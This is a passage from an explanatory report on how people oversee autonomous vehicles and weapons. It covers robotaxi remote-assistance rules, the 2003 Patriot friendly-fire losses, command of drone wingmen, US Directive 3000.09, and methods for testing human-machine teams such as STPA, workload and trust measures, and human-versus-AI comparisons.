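One person can move between roles during a single incident. Under these definitions, a Tesla employee who suggests a new path is a remote assistant, but becomes a remote driver if they take over the steering. California originally proposed a special permit for both roles, but the final rules require one only for remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Remote assistants need an ordinary driving licence, which may be foreign.

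About half of Waymo's agents are based in the Philippines and licensed there, which a senator's staff consider an unnecessary risk. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local road rules and leaves the most complex incidents, such as collisions, to a team in the United States. A driving licence is weak evidence that someone can judge a blocked street from camera images, so training for each kind of request probably matters more.

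The rules set no maximum number of cars per assistant, but a company must explain how it decides how many assistants to have available. Since July 2026, it must also answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, through staff who know the car's situation. Limits on working hours apply to remote drivers of heavy lorries but not to remote drivers of cars.

When a car has no driver, police officers have no one to ticket. California's new rules let them send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead, starting in July 2026 according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California State Assembly notes that the notice has no specified penalty.

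Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Uber's safety driver and the owner of a car with driver assistance would therefore both still be drivers. In an authorised self-driving car, a person who could take the controls but isn't using them is the "user-in-charge". That person is generally not liable for how the car drives itself, but must take over when it issues a proper request. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed company must oversee the journey.

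California specifies the work of remote staff in detail but lets each company decide how many to use. The British Act makes clear which organisation is responsible for an empty car, but its categories don't describe what a remote assistant needs to see or know.

### Which changes companies tested first

California requires companies to test their vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before starting commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Cars must cover 50,000 miles in each test phase, and heavy lorries 500,000. The driverless phase also tests the remote assistants, at least on everyday problems. But Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so it covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. A few test cars could take months to cover that distance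 and never send the assistants two requests at once.

Companies also test remote assistants individually. Waymo's agents practise on recordings of real events and must pass a test for each type of request. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and spent several days at one of the centres. It confirmed that Waymo followed an industry standard for training and that its agents advised the cars without driving them. The blackout the same year showed that a company can still have too few agents, even if they are well trained.

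Other changes came after incidents. Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time only after a death. San Francisco's safety officials complained about stalled robotaxis for years before a 2024 state law required a staffed emergency line. That requirement took effect only after the blackout.

California now also requires companies to report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away, on the spot or remotely. Each report must include how long the car was stopped and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time. The reports will show how often remote advice wasn't enough, but companies still don't have to report how often their cars request it.

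## How are armed forces revising crew roles around autonomous systems?

The US Army gave soldiers the job of monitoring Patriot, an automated ground-based weapon that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Army then changed how it trains Patriot crews, and the Air Force took over the decision to fire. The Air Force now has to decide who will command the drones it is developing to fly with its fighters.

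### Patriot in 2003

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the best account of what went wrong. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the Army could tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot works lower in the atmosphere, where the radar picture is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. So when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

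In the 1991 Gulf War, crews had to intercept Iraqi ballistic missiles. A missile approaching at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 45 kilometres in half a minute, which leaves little time for a person to approve each step. Crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army left the war confident in automation despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced crews' training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about automation in air defence but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training to be more cautious.

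Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft. In the first, the system classified a Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then wanted a second check before each launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the order led directly to a launch. The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found the F-18.

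The commanders' precaution had turned a preparatory step into the approval to fire. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

His account is not neutral, because he was defending his own warning. But he wrote it 11 years before the losses, and the Army's board also criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking.

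### What the Army changed

The quickest change was to the chain of command. After the F-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This made another mistaken launch less likely, but it in effect took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

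The general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the general also worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". The laboratory's team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 studying the losses, interviewing people and observing training.

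The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong and added more oversight of decisions to fire. Trainees now practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's identification of a target. But the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and it still moves soldiers to other jobs before they become truly proficient. Similar errors still occur in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events depart from the test script. In *Controlling armed robots*, the same psychologist, Hawley, describes the Army as slowly backing away from fully automatic use after 25 years of experience.

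Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode. He is unsure what training would be adequate, because people are poor at sustained monitoring. Longer courses alone might therefore not have been enough.

Part of the problem may lie in how armed forces buy equipment. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines the Patriot losses alongside the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The US Navy first blamed the ship's crew, but later investigations also found problems with the navigation software. The Navy's review noted that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on sailors trained on older equipment. Like Sparrow and colleagues, Hawley criticises the usual military practice of considering soldiers last. The design is hard to change by the time soldiers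 discover that one order has two meanings.

### Who commands a drone wingman?

The US Air Force is trying to involve operators earlier with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. It originally expected fighter pilots to direct the drones, so people often call them "loyal wingmen".

*Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) describes an early concern from Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, who supported the drones but warned that directing them could overwhelm pilots. She thought their effectiveness would depend mainly on how well they worked with people, and less on their weapons and sensors. She wanted operators involved from early in development.

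Her concern about workload is reasonable, because the basic fan-out formula assumes a supervisor has nothing else to do. A fighter pilot already has to fly an aircraft, watch for threats and coordinate with other pilots. The drones are also likely to need new instructions when the enemy does something unexpected, which is when the pilot is busiest.

CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* considers whether the drones should answer to a pilot or to a command centre. A controller in another aircraft is a third possibility. Each arrangement gives a different person the extra work:

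| Where the controller is | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| In the fighter | The pilot sees the fight at first hand and knows the plan | The pilot has little attention to spare |
| In another aircraft | A specialist can concentrate on the drones | The specialist has to keep up with the fighter pilot's intentions |
| On the ground | Several people can share the work and take shifts | Control depends on long-distance links that an enemy may jam |

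A force could also divide control of its drones among people in different roles. For example, a ground crew could launch the drones and fly them to the area, a controller in the air could assign their tasks, and the fighter pilot could have authority only to call them closer or send them away. The pilot would have less to do, but there would be two handovers at which people could misunderstand who was in control.

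### What the flights have shown

Flight tests have demonstrated parts of all three arrangements. *F-22 Pilot Controls Drone Wingman*, a blog post on military AI, describes a pilot in a single-seat F-22 who used a tablet to command a drone in flight over a Nevada test range. This shows that one person can fly a fighter and give a drone orders, at least in a planned demonstration, but it is weak evidence about combat, where the pilot would also have to deal with an enemy.

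In a 2026 demonstration, the pilot of an F-35 on the ground communicated over a satellite link with an airborne MQ-20, a drone standing in for the future wingman, according to European Security & Defence's *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026). The test showed that the link worked, but it could not show whether the pilot would have had time to use it while flying.

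In a mock air battle, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works had a human battle manager supervise AI software that sent commands directly to the autopilots of L-29 jets. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* reports that this was the third such test and the first with a battle manager supervising in real time. It also notes that aircraft able to carry a pilot are useful stand-ins for drones because US rules severely restrict uncrewed flights.

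In February 2026, two Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) prototypes flew with autonomy software. A person on the ground managed the first, the YFQ-42A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, compared the software to a student pilot that must first show it can stay in its assigned space and avoid other aircraft. The flights were therefore much too early to test who should command the drones in combat.

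The clearest change by late 2026 is that operational personnel are running trials. Jensen's unit exists to work out how the Air Force will use the drones while engineers are still developing them. In April 2026, the Air Force reported that the unit had completed an exercise with the other prototype, the YFQ-44A, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Jensen said in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that operational personnel, rather than engineers or test pilots, had prepared and controlled the aircraft on every sortie.

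This resembles the early experiments with real operators that Sparrow and colleagues recommended in 2018. The unit also looks beyond the person giving orders to the drones. A speaker in the Air & Space Forces Association's panel recording *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* said that the work covers everything from supplies to maintenance. The ground crew's job matters because an uncrewed jet has no pilot to report problems such as stiff controls after a flight.

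The Air Force's announcement describes refined procedures for deploying and maintaining the drones, but doesn't give the number of drones per operator, the operators' workload or their errors. It is good evidence that operators are taking part earlier, but doesn't yet show that one division of work is better than another.

Early use also carries a risk that operators may have to handle unusual situations the software can't, as Patriot crews did. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of fighters and advanced aircraft, argued that an 85% solution in service today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. His argument is stronger if the missing 15% is range or speed, which operators can plan around.

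### Separate forces at sea

Some analysts doubt that armed forces should mix crewed and uncrewed units so closely. The US Navy has experimented with uncrewed vessels for more than a decade, including in Task Force 59 in the Middle East. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank that ran wargames for the Navy, said these experiments mostly explored how uncrewed systems could serve crewed units as remote sensors, decoys or extra missile stores. That suggests the experiments added equipment to existing commands more than they changed who commands or how many sailors a ship needs.

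*Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* (Fabey, 2026) reports Clark's conclusion that the Navy should rely more on operations using only uncrewed systems. Clark argues that mixed teams waste the strengths of both crewed and uncrewed systems. For example, a submarine can stay hidden only if the drones working with it are equally hard to detect. Such drones would also need a long range, which would make them expensive, so the Navy could afford fewer of them and would be less willing to lose them.

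The argument is strong for stealthy submarines and aircraft but weaker for a group of surface ships. Clark acknowledged that a medium-sized uncrewed vessel could carry extra missiles for a carrier group. His conclusion also rests on wargames and analysis, which compare plans under stated assumptions but can't show how well sailors would carry them out.

An uncrewed force would still need people to run it. Officers on a carrier might no longer have to direct drones while defending their own ship, but someone elsewhere would have to plan the drones' mission, decide what they may attack and find out what happened if they didn't return. Separating crewed and uncrewed forces could reduce the workload of crews at sea but make the remote staff's job harder, since nobody would be close enough to take over.

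The Pentagon plans to organise some of this work under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should reach its first level of readiness by October 2027. The memo also set 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the military services to establish robotics career fields and ratings (the Navy's term for enlisted specialities).

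Dedicated careers could address one of Hawley's complaints, because specialists might stay in the job long enough to become proficient. But these are plans, and a new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. Giving operators a dedicated job title also doesn't determine how much practice they get.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy allows all of these arrangements. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how many people that takes, where they should be or whether they must approve each shot.

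The directive distinguishes weapons by what they leave the operator to decide. Some weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them.

| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or a specific group of targets | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Monitors while the weapon selects and attacks targets, and can intervene | Required, except for certain defensive uses against objects such as incoming missiles |
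| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which can then select and attack targets alone | Required, except for some uses of non-lethal, non-physical force against objects |

The defensive exception covers weapons that protect bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones from attacks that are very fast or involve many targets at once. It could include a system like Patriot when it protects a base from missiles under human supervision. The extra review might therefore not apply to the kind of weapon whose crews had trouble in 2003, although ordinary testing and approval still would.

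The directive sets more detailed requirements for the interface. It must be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by clearly showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take. It must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements would have been relevant to the F-18 loss, in which the director needed to know that making a launcher ready would cause it to fire.

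Under the directive, a substantially changed weapon needs a new senior review if it no longer fits its original approval. It lists changes to algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected countermeasures, but not cuts to crew training like the Army's after 1991. Although the directive requires suitable training, a cut alone would not clearly trigger another senior review.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for repeating an ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version, which the organisation wanted made more precise. The United States has defended the ambiguity as deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation. That is a good reason not to prescribe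 one role for every weapon, but the ambiguous wording also makes it hard for a tester to fail a system unless the programme first defines what judgement its operators must be able to exercise.

The operator's role can also depend more on policy than on the machine. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack under supervision. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to strike. A commander could change that role by order, without modifying the aircraft.

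### Has the directive changed since 2023?

The January 2023 version of the directive was still in force in July 2026. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the department would limit the danger if a new version shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement.

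NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (October 2026) described a congressional watchdog's report that some AI weapons and projects did not closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. A revised directive would therefore show what the Pentagon requires, but not necessarily what operators are doing.

### How close should the person be?

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger, uses a wrong decision of his own to argue for keeping a person close. In a 2009 battle in Afghanistan, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but that it should not have made the decision.

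Ramos argues that close combat on the ground requires people to interpret behaviour. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier can judge which from the surrounding situation. His own case fits this argument poorly, because human judgement failed even with good information. It better supports his point about responsibility, because he could immediately tell his commander that the decision had been his.

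He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or high altitudes. The important difference between settings is how easily a sensor can mistake one thing for another, and the Patriot losses show that an air-defence radar can make such mistakes too.

Speed is the main argument for giving these systems more autonomy. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that involving a person in missile defence adds a delay that makes an interception less likely, though people still have an essential role. Hawley agrees that some situations require near-autonomous operation, such as an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, when an operator who checked each target might let several through. He wants crews to learn from experience when to rely on the system and when to check it.

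But speed can also be a reason for more caution. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026. Defenders must respond before an incoming missile hits, but an army planning an attack can often wait. The need for a fast response in missile defence is therefore a poor justification for rushing approval of a target list.

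If an enemy jams the radio link, an operator can't approve a strike or call it off. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed the V2U in 2025, an attack drone that can work without radio control and can reportedly find, select and attack targets by itself. Ukraine kept more of the decision with people in its June 2025 attack on Russian airfields. Operators selected the final groups of targets, and the drones could then adjust their flight and continue if they lost the signal.

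An operator can approve an attack before losing the link to the drones, which keeps a person involved, but the decision can go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be 10 kilometres away in any direction, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres and identify which vehicles belonged to the original group.

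Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or obtain further input if it can't complete an attack within the limits its commander and operator intended. Without a radio link, it can only stop. The operator's main job is then to set the area, time limit and target description before launch, narrowly enough that their judgement will still be valid when the weapon arrives.

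## How is a human-machine team tested before it enters service?

An operator who sets limits for a weapon before launch may set them too wide, or misunderstand what the weapon will do within them. Testers try to find such problems before anyone depends on the team. They must study the person and the machine together, because a drone that flies perfectly can still fail its mission if the commander misreads its alerts. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) write in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that military testing has focused on the machine's performance and reliability and not on how it works with its operators.

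A test programme usually starts with cheap, safe methods and moves on to expensive, realistic ones. For the river search drones, it might look like this:

| Stage | Who or what takes part | Example of a question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk analysis | Engineers and operators with a diagram of who controls what | Could a drone leave a victim while the commander thinks it is staying? | Finds possible failures but not how often they happen |
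| Simulated autonomy | Software models of the drones and the commander | Should the commander approve every sighting or only doubtful ones? | The modelled commander behaves as the programmer assumed |
| Simulator | Real commanders, simulated drones | How soon does the commander notice that a drone has stopped? | No cold, wind or real danger |
| Live trial | Real commanders and drones, with safety staff | Can the commander read the screen in bright sun? | Few flights, and the safety staff change the team |
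| Operational test | Ordinary crews on realistic missions | Can a typical crew find people in time? | Comes late, when changes are expensive |

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Air Force divides testing. Developmental testing centres on flight safety and technical specifications, while operational testing deals with tactics and operating concepts. This division suits human-machine teams poorly because the way operator and machine share tasks is both a tactic and part of the design. If developmental testers check only the specification, they may pass a drone that no ordinary crew can use. The Department of Defense wants teaming and calibrated trust tested during development, partly to avoid costly rework.

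Hobbs and colleagues describe one way to make the early stages of spacecraft testing realistic. They connect the software to a simulator that moves a virtual spacecraft in response to each command. Traditional tests often feed the software recorded data instead, so its decisions don't affect what happens next. Hobbs and colleagues leave collaboration with people to later work, but the same principle applies to operators. Recorded video can test whether a commander recognises a victim, but not whether they would cope with a drone that their own earlier order had sent to the wrong place.

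### Looking for hazards on paper

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method of finding hazards in the way people and machines control one another. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of the orders each person or machine can give and the information that comes back. For each order, they ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, give it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

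System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is useful for human-machine teams because an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) illustrates the method with an uncrewed aircraft that is low on fuel and about to land. The aircraft infers the crosswind at the landing site from how far it slips sideways at altitude, wrongly decides that the wind is too strong, and aborts the landing. Its remote operator, who has a report from the ground that the wind is acceptable, expects it to land and so doesn't order it to. Separate tests of the software and the operator could easily miss this problem.

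Bowers, of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas, of MIT, also applied STPA to flight tests of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. Neural networks flew the jet by setting its roll rate, throttle and vertical acceleration. Developers had trained the networks in simulation with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error.

The jet already had several safeguards. Its flight computer capped excessive commands and switched the network off at certain speeds and altitudes, and a remote pilot could disable the network at any time. The test programme had also completed the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The analysts then held three sessions of four, five and two days, and part of that time went on training. They assumed the network could do anything at any moment and asked whether the safeguards would be enough.

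According to the Department of Defense, they found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The findings included these:

- The flight computer capped the size of each command but didn't block dangerous combinations of commands or swings that kept growing.
- The procedures for handover between person and network were ambiguous in some cases.
- The remote pilot had no direct sign of whether the network was flying. The display showed that "autonomy mode" was on, but this didn't always mean that the network had control.
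- The automatic manoeuvre that steadied the aircraft before giving it back to the pilot might itself be unsafe.

The ambiguous display could have caused mode confusion. A pilot who wrongly believes the network is flying may leave the aircraft uncontrolled.

The case is good evidence that the ordinary reviews had missed problems, but it doesn't show that STPA finds more than other methods, because no other team spent eleven days using a different method. The Department of Defense also warns that the quality of STPA's results depends heavily on the analysts and that the method doesn't estimate how likely an accident is.

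The analysis also came after the design was fixed, so the testers had to compensate for some faults with extra procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend using STPA during design. They analysed the roles of a test crew, which included a test conductor, an operator for the autonomy software and a pilot in a chase aircraft. A service crew would have different roles and would need its own analysis.

### Simulating the operator

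Testers can simulate both the machine and the operator in software, which lets them compare many divisions of work before they build any of them. Singh and Szajnfarber simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone films the road ahead, a person or an AI system classifies the footage as clear or not clear, and a person or an AI system chooses the next road. The ground vehicle drives along it, and the cycle repeats until the vehicle arrives. The AI works faster than the simulated person, but its performance is less consistent and varies a lot with the terrain.

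The researchers then changed how the person and the AI worked together. In one version, the person had to approve the AI's classifications. In another, the person classified the footage, and the AI overruled them if it disagreed and was clearly more confident. In a third, each classified the types of terrain that suited them best.

Changing only the person's role significantly changed the results, although the technical performance stayed the same. The combined teams' results didn't simply fall between those of the person alone and the AI alone. Using a larger map with the same density of mines also changed how some of the arrangements ranked. A fire service that finds the best division of work on a short stretch of river therefore can't assume it will also be best on a long one.

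The weakness of these simulations is the simulated person. In the approval version, this person requires less confidence from the AI after each correct decision and 20% more after the vehicle hits a mine, whereas a real soldier might refuse to use the AI at all after one explosion. The simulations can help testers discard poor arrangements and choose conditions for later trials, but they can't show how real operators will behave.

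### Bringing in real operators

Military testers distinguish between live tests, which use real people and equipment; virtual tests, which put real people in simulators; and constructive tests, which simulate both. Testers can also combine these methods. For example, a river commander could direct two real drones and four simulated ones on the same screen. That would test the commander's workload with six drones without the cost and danger of flying all six.

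Simulators are especially useful for rare and dangerous events. Testers can falsify a sensor reading, introduce a software fault or make three drones request help at once, then repeat the identical event with another commander. The Department of Defense cautions that these events may not capture the complexity of real conditions.

In live trials, testers need protection against the machine's mistakes. One option is *runtime assurance*, in which simple, predictable software monitors the autonomous system and takes over if the system is about to leave safe limits. This allows bolder experiments, but operators who know the software will intervene may watch the system less closely, and each intervention means they no longer have to act themselves. Testers should therefore record each intervention as a case the team didn't resolve, even if the mission succeeded.

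Military operational tests also need realistic adversaries, according to *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO). The choice of people matters as much as the choice of mission. A fire service testing a search drone, for example, should include volunteers who last used it two months ago and have them search at dusk, because it would learn little from watching its keenest drone enthusiast on a calm morning.

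### What the measures miss

Testers use several measures because each leaves out something important. Mission outcome is the most obvious one. Suppose a river team finds the victim in nine trials out of ten, but in three of those nine the commander overlooked the alert and the boat crew happened to see the person. The 90% success rate would hide a serious problem with how the team handles alerts.

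In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue that mission outcomes can't reveal a team's vulnerabilities. They divide measures into capability (what the team could do before the test), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (what they achieve), and apply these categories to the person, the machine and the team. Some qualities exist only at team level, such as whether members understand their roles and whether work can pass from an overloaded member to another.

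This gives testers a good checklist but doesn't set a passing score. Wojton and colleagues also say their framework can show whether a team is effective in general, not only in the observed task. A single mission can't show that, however much testers measure.

**Situation awareness.** A common method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Testers freeze a simulation, as in Kaber and Endsley's game with coloured boxes, and ask the operator questions about it. They might ask a river commander which drone has stopped, why it stopped and which will run out of power first. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records.

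SAGAT is more objective than asking people how aware they felt. But it depends partly on memory, so a commander who would normally look up the battery level may score low without being in any difficulty. The questions can also teach people what to watch. Testers can't pause a live trial on a real river, so they have to ask questions while the work continues, which adds to the team's workload.

People rate their workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, by scoring mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, usually from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare the six items in pairs to give them weights, but many researchers just use the unweighted average. A commander with ratings of 80, 20, 90, 40, 70 and 60 has the same average, 60, as one who gives 60 for every item, but the first is under severe time pressure and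 may need a different remedy.

People usually give these ratings after the task, so a rating for a mostly quiet half hour may not reflect two minutes of overload. A low score may also come from a bored operator who has stopped paying attention.

Trust scales measure how strongly people agree with statements such as "I can rely on this system", but people don't always act on these attitudes. A commander may distrust the drones but accept every alert because there is no time to check. Sparrow and colleagues therefore list reliance as a separate measure. They also want testers to assess how the machine works with people, including how accurately it interprets their actions and whether it contacts them at suitable times.

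A trust score also means little unless testers measure the machine's reliability in the same conditions.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

The most direct test of calibrated trust is whether operators accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An overall accuracy figure can hide whether they do. Suppose two commanders each receive 100 alerts, 90 showing a real victim and 10 showing a log.

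| | Commander A | Commander B |
|---|---|---|
| Real victims accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Logs rejected | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Commander A accepts every alert, while commander B checks the images. If snow made the vision model worse, so that only 60 of 100 alerts were real, commander A would make 60 correct decisions. Commander B would still make 90 if the images were no harder to judge.

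That doesn't make B the better commander in good weather, because although A sends the boat to ten logs, B leaves nine people in the water. If the test counts these two kinds of error separately, the fire service can decide how many wasted trips it will accept to avoid missing one victim.

Rare errors make this measure difficult to use. If one alert in 100 is false, a trial with 200 alerts will contain about two false ones, far too few to judge a commander. Testers can add false alerts in a simulator, but if they add too many, people will learn to distrust a machine that is reliable in service. Testers also need to count the victims that the model doesn't report, because neither commander's score shows whether they would notice a person whom the drone had missed.

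### Comparing the team with each member alone

A team can perform well and still do worse than one of its members would alone. Testers can detect this only by running the same task with the person alone, the machine alone and the two together.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares human-AI teams with people alone and AI alone, using 370 measurements from 106 experiments. On average, the teams performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

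They illustrate the pattern with one set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

For hotel reviews, the team did worse than the AI alone. A comparison only with people working alone would have missed this, because both teams outperformed them, by 14 and 9 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This explanation is plausible, but their analysis doesn't test it directly.

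In October 2026 the same researchers published a larger analysis, this time of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two alone, by 0.35.

Only 171 of these measurements, about 9%, included the AI working alone. The rest could not show whether the team did worse than the AI alone. Those 171 may come from unusual experiments, so the size of the team's loss relative to the AI is less certain than the size of its gain over people alone.

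In the 2024 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports careful function allocation, but the analysis calls the result exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. The automated method may also have introduced errors, since samples of only 30 papers were checked at each stage.

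Neither analysis shows whether a drone needs a commander, because the commander may be there mainly to prevent a rare disaster. But if a team scores lower than the machine alone, the developers should be able to say what the person is for and then test whether the person can do it. If the commander is there to stop a drone from diving towards a crowd, the trial needs to include such a dive.

Some tasks have no useful comparison because the human or the machine can't do them alone; nobody can watch six video feeds properly, for instance. The comparison also takes a lot of data. Testers need about 240 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 81% from one of 90% at the usual standard of statistical significance. A fire service can't stage hundreds of rescues, so it would have to make most of this comparison in a simulator and use live trials to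 check that the results are realistic.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked in March 2026 for a common test system that could examine any contractor's AI. Defense News' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that the system should let experts assess workload, usability and mission performance with people alone, AI alone and both together.

### One missed threat, five causes

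A comparison can show that a team has failed but not why. Sparrow and colleagues describe a radar that detects targets on the ground, with software that draws the operator's attention to threats. In their example, the operator keeps missing one type of threat. They list five possible causes, and the table adds examples of what testers could record and what engineers might then change.

| Cause | What would reveal it | Possible remedy |
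|---|---|---|
| The radar doesn't detect the threat | The raw radar signals | A better sensor or a lower detection threshold |
| The software detects it but classifies it wrongly | The log of classifications | More varied training data |
| The software classifies it correctly but decides that no cue is needed | The log of its reasoning | A different rule for issuing cues |
| The software chooses a poor way to alert the operator | A recording of the screen and sounds | A clearer alert |
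| The operator doesn't notice the cue | Eye tracking and an interview | Less work, a better display or more training |

All five causes look the same in the mission results, and several may occur together. If the testers recorded only the operator, they might see that the operator never looked at the threat and recommend more training, even if the software had never issued a cue. If they recorded only the software, they might see a correct cue and conclude that the system worked. They need both records, timed by the same clock, to follow the threat from the radar to the operator's decision.

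Once testers know the cause, they have to determine whether anyone can remove it. This type of radar distinguishes moving objects from a still background. Fast vehicles stand out, so engineers should be able to fix a radar that misses them. Slow vehicles can resemble branches moving in the wind, so reducing false alarms means missing more of these vehicles. The radar may be unable to distinguish some stationary vehicles from their surroundings. Operator training can't change that, so the crew needs another way to find those vehicles.

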